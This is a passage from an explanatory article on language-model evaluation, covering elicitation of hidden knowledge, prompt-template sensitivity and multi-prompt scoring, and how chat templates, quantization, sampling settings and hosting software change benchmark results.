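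Later versions of the puzzle show that a correct answer may prove only a narrow ability. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that tries to keep its questions out of training data, introduced a harder version because models had come close to 100% on the original and because BIG-Bench tasks may have leaked into GPT-4's training data. The new version identifies people by where they are and adds chains of statements that don't help solve the puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini later scored 100% on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) added another version, in which some people vouch for each other in a circle so that nobody can tell whether they are lying, and o3-mini scored 28.8%. Its earlier perfect score proved that it could follow one kind of chain, but not that it could reason logically in general.

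The low score might have been partly due to prompting. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), researchers trained one model to write prompts for another. On the Extra Hard version of Web of Lies, the prompted model scored 52% with a prompt that only defined truth-tellers and liars, and 67% with one that introduced symbols for "same as" and "different from".

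### Knowledge that sampling misses

Web of Lies is a reasoning task, where better instructions can change how a model works. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead used plain facts, such as who wrote a book, to test the expectation that a model either has the answer or lacks it. The researchers studied three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They sampled 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing from the list.

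They then measured knowledge by ranking:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

They calculated K using scores observable from outside the model, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is right. They also calculated it using a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

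One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 samples, it never produced the dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", although it did produce "Volvo". Ranking by probability put the correct answer above the incorrect one in 3 of 8 pairs, while ranking by the probe did so in all 8.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples. By the formula for repeated failures, the model's success rate on each of these questions is below 0.3% for that wording and those settings, yet its internal activity still distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

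Whether that counts as knowledge is debatable. The probe is itself a small trained model, and a user who doesn't know the answer cannot add it to the list. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. If a model has a capability only when some achievable set-up can elicit it, much of this hidden knowledge is not yet a capability. The study also tested only small models and four types of fact. It used one wording per question, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

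Later work found ways to recover some of these facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four differently phrased questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

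In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The hint gives away part of the answer, so it is useful for diagnosis but not something a user could apply. A plausible but wrong first token made accuracy worse. Many of the errors that remained with the correct hint may involve facts that the models lack.

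Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, took a statistical approach called KnowSum. They asked nine models 30,000 times each to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sources, and counted how often each genuine theorem appeared. To estimate how many more a model could name, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of species they haven't yet seen:

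estimated total = N_seen + Σ_s h_s n_s

N_seen is the number of different theorems that appeared, n_s is the number that appeared exactly s times, and h_s is a weight that depends on how far ahead the estimate extrapolates. The sum covers only small values of s, stopping somewhere between 6 and 10. If many theorems appeared just once or twice, there are probably many others that could easily have appeared but didn't.

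GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o only 702, but GPT-4o named a larger number of rare ones. Its estimated total was therefore higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5. From these and other experiments on diseases, document searches and open-ended questions, Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge.

That range is a loose summary of their results. On theorems, seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total, and Llama-3-70B had named 84%. On answering biomedical questions, the shares were only 10–15%, while the method found no unseen diseases for one Qwen model. The estimates also extend to 100 times as many answers, but the researchers checked their predictions against real data only up to three times as many. They also acknowledge that being able to name a theorem is different from understanding it.

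### How far the asymmetry goes

Success is weaker proof of capability than Gwern's line suggests, because a model can succeed by luck or from memory. A program that guesses the answers to five true-or-false questions has a 3% chance of getting them all right. If fifty people each ask it five questions, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them sees a perfect score.

GPT-3 would answer absurd questions as if they made sense, and replied to one user that the sun has one eye. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* presented a prompt that got the model to reply "Yo be real" to such questions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested a modified version, which also allowed "I don't know", on further questions and published every result. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to sensible questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. The original prompt had shown that the model could give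 the right reply to nonsense, but not that it could reliably distinguish nonsense from sensible questions.

Failure, for its part, can be good evidence of inability, depending on how likely the tester was to find the ability if it existed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot do a task. Each set-up they try has a probability r of revealing the ability if the model has it. After m independent set-ups have failed, the probability that the model has the ability is

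(1 − r)^m / ((1 − r)^m + 1)

If a model is initially 50% likely to have an ability, five failures with careless set-ups that would each reveal it only 10% of the time lower that probability to 37%. Five failures with good set-ups that would each reveal it half the time lower the probability to 3%. The failures never prove that the model lacks the ability, but at 3% most people would reasonably stop looking.

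Nobody knows r exactly, but testers can look for signs that it is low. The research group Epoch AI ran Yi-34B-Chat 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, and the model averaged 15%. Random guessing would have averaged 25%, so ignorance alone could not explain the result. The model often failed to give its answer in the required form, and the grader gave no points for those questions. All 16 runs had this fault, so they were no better than one run at revealing what the model knew. Five rewordings of a question have the same problem if they all use the same faulty template.

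## How wording and format change the score

Benchmarks and most careful testers put each question into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout with a gap for the question. Someone has to choose the template, and many others would usually mean the same thing to a human reader. They might use different punctuation, number the answer options instead of lettering them, list the options in another order or phrase the instruction differently. Spot-checkers make the same choices, usually without noticing. (The chat template, the markers that the serving software puts around each turn, is a separate matter.)

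### Why the template matters

A prompt's template can change which answer a model chooses. The model computes its scores from every token in the prompt, including the punctuation, so a different layout shifts the scores slightly. If two answers have nearly equal scores, the shift can reverse their order. Some models also favor a particular letter or position, so moving the right answer from B to D changes how likely the model is to choose it.

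*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. The model correctly answered dogs, but switched to chickens when "Answers" in the template became "ANSWERS". The researchers hid different combinations of words from the model to estimate how strongly each group of words pushed it towards the right answer. The push from "lay" and "eggs" together hardly changed, but the push from "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to just below zero. The change to "ANSWERS" had apparently disrupted how the model handled "NOT".

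A template can also change the form of a reply without changing the answer. One version might lead a model to write "B" and another "I have chosen option B". If the grader recognises only the first form, the model will score lower with the second template.

### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how prompt layout affects scores. It treats a template as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a gap for text. It varies the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering without changing the words. The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mostly with open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The median gap between the best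 and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and gaps reached 76 points for Llama-2-13B.

Some of these gaps came from tiny changes. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one task from 4% to 83%. The task had four possible answers, so the first score was far below the 25% expected from guessing. This case is extreme, but 11% of the single changes that Sclar and colleagues sampled moved accuracy by five points or more.

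Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling. It tracks each format's estimated accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for every format, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's estimate. Poor formats soon stop getting the highest draw, which leaves more runs for promising ones. Halfway through its allotted runs, the tool switches to searching for the worst format. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, running 5% of the combinations was enough to estimate the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats to within two points.

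The best format for one model was often not the best for another, so comparing models with a single format could favour one of them. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied the wording of the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases for 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and kept about 200 per task. For another 14 tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers, counting a smaller test of OpenAI models.

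In one task, models had to write a word without a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase of the instruction and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, the researchers found two paraphrases that put the models in largely opposite orders. Some of these reversals must be due to sampling error, because there were some 20,000 pairs of paraphrases per task to choose from and at most 100 questions per paraphrase. Still, for 21 of the 25 tasks, the researchers found statistically significant differences in performance between instructions.

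### Is the grader to blame?

Both studies relied at least partly on rigid scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the tasks from BIG-Bench, the collection that includes Web of Lies. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. When they instead checked whether the reply began with the right answer, the share of single changes that moved accuracy by at least five points rose from 11% to 24%. The apparent effect of these changes therefore depended on the scoring method.

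Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring of this kind. They tested four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They ran 12 templates on each of six benchmarks and, where possible, scored the results both with the benchmark's usual rigid method and with a language model. They gave this model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and asked whether the reply matched the reference in meaning.

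On multiple-choice tests, the rigid method took the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without looking at a written reply. One of the 12 templates, however, contains the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give most of its probability to "I", so the options' remaining probabilities may be a poor guide to its answer. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories and film scripts, the rigid method counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference was "50 years".

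The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. With rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judging model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings were also more stable with the judging model. The table shows the average agreement between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship.

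| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 4 open, 3 closed | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Rigid scoring worked well on MATH because the scoring program simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. A carefully written parser can therefore do as well as a judging model. On GPQA Diamond, rankings remained unstable even with the judging model.

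In the multiple-choice comparison, the models wrote out a reply for the judge but not for the rigid method, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better marking and how much from letting the models answer in their own way. Either way, the 65-point range was a poor measure of what Gemma-2 knew about science.

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other 27% overall, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The researchers present the result as evidence of stability, which it is for benchmark averages, because these gains and losses largely cancel out. A spot-checker who tries one question in one wording can't tell whether another wording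 would have changed the result.

### What remains sensitive

More recent tests broadly support Hua and colleagues on average scores. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different template, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. It then ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the margin of error around 77% is about six points. The test could therefore have missed a real effect of a few points, but it rules out swings as large as those of 2023. Epoch AI says that prompts still matter much more in agentic tests, where a model works through a task in steps using tools.

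*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked models to reply with a letter. For each kind of change, the table shows how many points a model lost under the version that lowered scores most, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level noise | Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Paraphrase |
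|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, while typos affected every model. Stray characters around the prompt mainly hurt the open-weight models, particularly the small one. Taking the worst version of each change exaggerates the losses somewhat, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so part of every figure is noise. Noise also affects their finding that a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, since any swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change in order.

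Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used a judging model, as Hua and colleagues did. They report that Phi-4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scored 93% on school mathematics with the original wording, 38% in the worst case and 99% in the best. The two extremes combine results across about 20 rewordings of each problem, so neither is the score on any one wording. The worst case counts a problem as solved only if the model got every version right. If a model had an independent 95% chance on each of 21 versions, it would get them all right on only 34% of problems. The 38% is therefore compatible with a high average on every kind of wording and need not contradict Hua and colleagues.

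Some of the failures may also come from faulty rewordings. One turned a sum about the thickness of four books into a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. That reply may have been right, because the part of the rewording that Thakur and colleagues print doesn't include the thicknesses. Another language model had approved the rewordings, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human judgement. Still, their data show that individual answers change much more than averages do, as the students' marks did in the earlier study.

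Qin and colleagues compared how sensitive 50 open-weight models were to templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Instruction-trained models were less sensitive than their base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity, mostly with the first example. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of them. These results describe changes in the models' internal calculations, many of which leave the answer unchanged, so they can't be converted into points on a benchmark.

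The effect of wording and format also depends on the type of question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared factual questions with survey questions about politics and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, it measured the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer. This share averaged 85% for factual questions and 79% for opinion questions. Replacing words with synonyms affected both types almost equally (94% and 93%), but when the layout changed, the share was 87% for factual questions and 74% for opinion questions.

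Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect in that study, reducing consistency to 49% for facts and 33% for opinions. These figures may be unreliable, because Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters but don't describe doing the same for reordered options. If they compared the letters without converting them, a model that always picked the same option would have looked inconsistent.

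These studies suggest that an ordinary paraphrase barely changes the average score of most recent instruction-trained models on factual or mathematical questions, as long as the grader can recognise a right answer in any form. Larger effects are still likely for small models, base models, messy input, opinion questions and tasks with many steps. Rewording can also change any model's answer to an individual question, even when its average score stays about the same.

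### Evaluating with several templates

Mizrahi and colleagues propose multi-prompt evaluation, which means running the same test with several templates and summarising the scores. The tester first fixes the rest of the set-up, so that only the template varies, and then collects templates that real users might write. A language model can produce them, but a person should check that the task is still the same. In Mizrahi and colleagues' study, 84–90% of the machine-written paraphrases passed this check, and leaving the faulty ones in hardly changed the rankings. Even a few templates are better than one. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on programming, using an established template and two paraphrases of it for each task.

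The tester then runs every template on the same questions and checks that the grader works with every template. If the grader is a model, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the scores. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave a judge 100 differently worded instructions for rating the answers of four similar models, and the ranking changed in 36% of cases. Checking a reply against a reference answer is easier than rating its quality, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge from two judges.

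If Yᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers question j correctly with template i, and 0 otherwise, the score for template i over J questions is

Sᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

With I templates, the three main summaries are

mean = (1/I) Σᵢ Sᵢ

maximum = the largest Sᵢ

spread = the largest Sᵢ − the smallest Sᵢ

Suppose a tester runs two models on 1,000 questions with four templates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
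| Template 1 | 70% | 52% |
| Template 2 | 72% | 80% |
| Template 3 | 68% | 61% |
| Template 4 | 74% | 67% |
| Mean | 71% | 65% |
| Maximum | 74% | 80% |
| Spread | 6 points | 28 points |

A tester who had used only template 1 would have put model A 18 points ahead, while template 2 alone would have put model B ahead by 8. The mean is the relevant score for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts, and model A's is higher. Model B has the higher maximum, which is the score to use for capability elicitation or for a company that will build one template into its product. The spread shows how badly a single template could mislead, and a large spread is a reason to read some of model B's failed answers before concluding anything about its ability.

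Mizrahi and colleagues found real cases like model B. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with the best template but averaged 17% over all the templates. For products that need both a high peak and reliability, they propose a combined score, maximum × (1 − (maximum − mean)), which is 0.72 for model A and 0.68 for model B.

### Choosing the best template without inflating the score

The maximum has a built-in bias if the tester picks the best template and reports its score on the same questions. The winner is likely to be a template that was lucky on those questions, and its score includes the luck. If m templates are equally good, with a true success rate of p, the expected score of the winner is roughly

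p + c × √(1 − ρ) × SE

SE is the standard error of one template's score. The correlation ρ measures how much the templates tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The number c is the average value of the largest of m random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 2.51 for 100.

With a true rate of 70% and 100 questions, SE is 4.6 points. If ρ is 0.5, the best of four templates will score about 73% on average, and the best of 100 about 78%, even though all the templates have the same true rate. With 1,000 questions, the bias for four templates falls to about one point.

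The solution is to choose the template on one set of questions and score it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over, so in this example the winning template's expected score on the new questions is 70% again. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using fresh questions for this reason. Their own maximum scores, however, are for the best of about 200 templates on the same questions used to pick it. Many of these scores are probably several points too high, but that error is far too small to explain a gap like Falcon-7B's.

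The same bias inflates the spread, because the worst template was probably unlucky. In the example with 100 questions, four equally good templates would show an average spread of nearly seven points. A tester can check whether a gap is real by rerunning only the best and worst templates on new questions.

### Estimating the whole distribution on a limited budget

Testing 100 templates in full takes 100 times as much computation as testing one. Polo and colleagues developed a method called PromptEval that treats the evaluation as a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. It runs only a small share of the cells and estimates the rest.

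PromptEval first picks which cells of the grid to run. It chooses at random but keeps the numbers balanced, so that each template gets about the same number of questions and each question appears with about the same number of templates. It then fits a statistical model to the results. In the simplest version, which comes from educational testing, the probability of a correct answer is

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

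where θᵢ describes how well template i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. A template with a θ of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a β of 0, and a 50% chance on one with a β of 1. Each result thus carries information about a whole row and a whole column. If a template fails only on questions that defeat the other templates too, the method doesn't hold those failures against it. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that similar templates can inform each other's estimates.

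Next, PromptEval fills in the cells that nobody ran. The estimated score for a template is

Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × (correct answers observed + sum of the predicted probabilities for the other questions)

Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. The median is the score for a typical template. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get.

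The method was tested on grids with a result for every template and question, so its estimates could be compared with the true distribution. In one grid, 15 open-weight models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, with 100 templates. Results equivalent to two ordinary runs, or 2% of the grid, were enough to estimate the distribution accurately. The extremes needed more data than the median, which is a drawback for elicitation because it depends on the top of the distribution.

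In the full MMLU results, averaging over subjects also hides variation between templates. Within a subject, most models had a gap of around 10 points between their best and worst templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the gaps were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Much of the variation within subjects may be luck. A subject has about 250 questions on average, and by the formula above, 100 equally good templates would show a gap of 7 to 11 points if ρ were between 0.5 and 0.75.

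PromptEval's simplest formula accounts for how much a template raises or lowers scores overall, but not for the template suiting some questions better than others. It can therefore estimate average scores well but miss many cases where changing the template changes whether the model answers a particular question correctly. Its percentiles also describe only the templates the tester included, so a fault shared by all 100 templates will lower even the 95th percentile.

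## How the software that runs an open model changes the score

After a tester finalizes a prompt, it passes through several pieces of software before reaching the weights, and the answer passes through more on its way back. Whoever runs the model chooses this software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 29 companies that hosted open-weight models in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices for the same model were usually similar, while speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied more. The study did not compare answer quality.

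Each step can fail in its own way, often without an error message, and the tester may blame the model:

| Step | What can go wrong | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Markers are missing or misplaced | Rambling replies, or tools that the model never uses |
| Tokenizer | A marker turns into ordinary text | Ignored instructions, stray symbols |
| Inference engine | Rounding differs, or support for a new model has bugs | Slightly different answers, occasionally gibberish |
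| Quantization | Too few bits per parameter | Slips in long reasoning, repetition |
| Sampling settings | The temperature doesn't suit the model | Erratic or looping answers |
| Reasoning effort | The host ignores the setting | Complete but less careful answers |
| Output limit | The text ends too early | A missing or empty answer |
| Answer parser | Software doesn't recognise a good reply | A wrong mark, or a tool call that never runs |

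### Chat templates and tokenizers

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and who is speaking. The chat template, a small program that comes with the weights, adds the same markers to a new conversation. The tokenizer should then turn each marker into a single reserved token. If it splits the marker into ordinary tokens instead, the model doesn't receive the signal it learned in training.

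vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such fault from symptom to cause. An engineer ran Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and sent it about 4,000 test requests. Many of them called for a tool, such as a search function. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, while the vLLM copy made only 218.

Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the marker for the start of the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed a chat template only the options that the template declared, and Kimi's template had not declared the option that adds this marker. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a different data format, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code. The parser required every tool call to have a label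 in a fixed format, so when the model wrote "search:2" without the expected prefix, the parser crashed and discarded the call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes used tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that lets the model generate only the names of available tools. Part of the official result therefore comes from Moonshot's software, and someone who runs the bare weights correctly may still get a worse result.

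Template faults still appeared in 2026. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* describes one that affected tool calling in every publisher's quantized copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In *Jinja2 prompt template fix to get GLM5.2 running in LM Studio*, a user describes a compressed GLM-5.2 that failed silently in one program and produced a template-parsing error in another. The developer's own files can also contain errors. The user report *Errors in chat template compared to spec* lists differences between the template OpenAI released with gpt-oss-120b and the specification it published.

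Using the official chat template can lower a model's score instead of raising it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually substantially, so the researchers left it out. A chat template prepares a model for conversation, which may not suit a test that requires only a bare answer. A tester who gets a surprisingly low score can run a few questions with and without the template.

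### Inference engines

The inference engine carries out the model's arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so two correct engines that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results. For example, if a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Like a small change of layout, such a difference can change which token the model outputs when two are nearly tied.

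Testers switch engines mainly for speed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one set of mathematics problems and measured about 12 tokens per second with Transformers, the standard research library, and 94 with llama.cpp, a program popular on home computers. At those speeds, a 10,000-token answer would take almost 14 minutes with Transformers and under two with llama.cpp.

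Settings within one engine can also matter. Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Detail*, ran five open-weight models on five tasks with every combination of three vLLM options, 9,000 runs in all. The options control how the engine calculates and reuses intermediate results. They are meant to save time and energy, but unexpectedly they could also change accuracy.

### Quantization

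Developers commonly release weights with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, compared with about 15 at 4 bits. The simplest way to shrink the weights is round-to-nearest. The software divides them into small groups, and each group gets a scale s that depends on the number of bits b:

s = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

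Round-to-nearest quantization stores each weight w as the whole number q = round(w / s), where s is a scale set by the largest weight in a group. When the model runs, the engine uses q × s in place of w. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.30 at 4 bits, 0.23 at 3 bits and 0 at 2 bits. Better methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and adjust the weights or the rounding so that the model's internal results change as little as possible.

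*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in three reasoning models. The table shows the range of scores across quantization methods for two of them. The "general" row averages three tests of common sense and broad knowledge.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, competition mathematics | 87% | 83–87% | 63–83% |
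| Qwen3-30B, school mathematics | 97% | 95–97% | 94–96% |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 73% | 72–73% | 69–71% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 77% | 50–80% | 20–63% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 94% | 91–96% | 89–96% |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 64% | 61–65% | 60–63% |

At 4 bits, the larger model lost little on any of these tests. The smaller model did badly only with round-to-nearest, which gave the 50% score; it scored 70–80% with the other four methods. At 3 bits, both models could still do school mathematics but lost many more points on competition problems, where a small error can spoil a long chain of reasoning. The competition test has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the drop from 77% to 20% is far too large for that.

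Quantized models also tended to reason at greater length. With one 3-bit method, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning on short programming tasks grew from 4,692 tokens to 54,018. The effect was much smaller at 4 bits, where GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-30B's reasoning by about 4% on average. Longer reasoning can cancel out the speed gained from quantization. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds on a set of reasoning problems at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits. Longer reasoning also makes the model more likely to hit an output limit, which would lower the score further.

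The quantization method matters even more at 2 bits. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that ordinary post-training quantization performed poorly on Qwen3 models. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, retraining the 2-bit model on its own answers scored more than 10 points higher than the best alternative. The retrained 4-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than every other 2-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

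The evidence is mixed for agentic tasks:

- *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1–3% on planning workflows and using tools but 10–15% on real-world applications.
- *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) found no clear loss in three sizes of Qwen 3.5. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16.
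- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no statistically significant loss for four programming models on competition problems, although the largest Qwen model scored consistently lower. The smallest changed how it worked. At 16 bits it mostly solved problems in one go, but at 4 bits it relied much more on running its program and revising it.

A 4-bit copy made with a good method is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a medium-sized model on short questions. It is riskier for small models, very long reasoning and complicated agent tasks. A failure by a 2-bit or 3-bit copy is weak evidence about the original weights. These studies mostly cover models of up to about 30 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current releases, some of which already come in 4-bit form. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the official weights of Kimi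 K3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash store most of the network in 4 bits, so a 4-bit copy of one of these models may be the original.

### Sampling settings, reasoning effort and output limits

After releasing Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot received many reports of odd benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to sampling settings, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Its service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. A top-p of 0.95 limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. A tester who sets the temperature to zero is therefore testing a different configuration from the one Moonshot uses.

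Reasoning effort tells some models how long to think before answering. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b through different hosts on AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition with 30 questions. It ran the test 32 times per host with reasoning effort set to "high". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores, and updated them on 20 August after some hosts had made repairs:

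| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft engineer, explained that Azure scored low because it had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". The fault lowered Azure's score by four questions out of 30. A user would have received sensible, complete answers and had no reason to suspect that the model could do better. CompactifAI's version was heavily compressed, and its maker had advertised such versions as retaining the original accuracy. Many scores were identical partly because a median over a 30-question test moves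 in large steps, which can hide small differences.

Epoch AI later found a similar fault in gpt-oss on Amazon's service. When requests went through OpenRouter, the effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester can check for this kind of fault by running a few hard questions at the lowest and highest levels and comparing token counts.

Output limits are easier to spot if the tester reads the raw answers. Verma's experiment with Qwen3-8B showed that too low a limit can produce a plausible but misleading score. With a hosted model, the tester may not control the limit. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras cut answers off below their advertised limits, even when the request set a higher limit. gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, the science test, so Epoch AI had to leave out hosts that did not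 allow that many.
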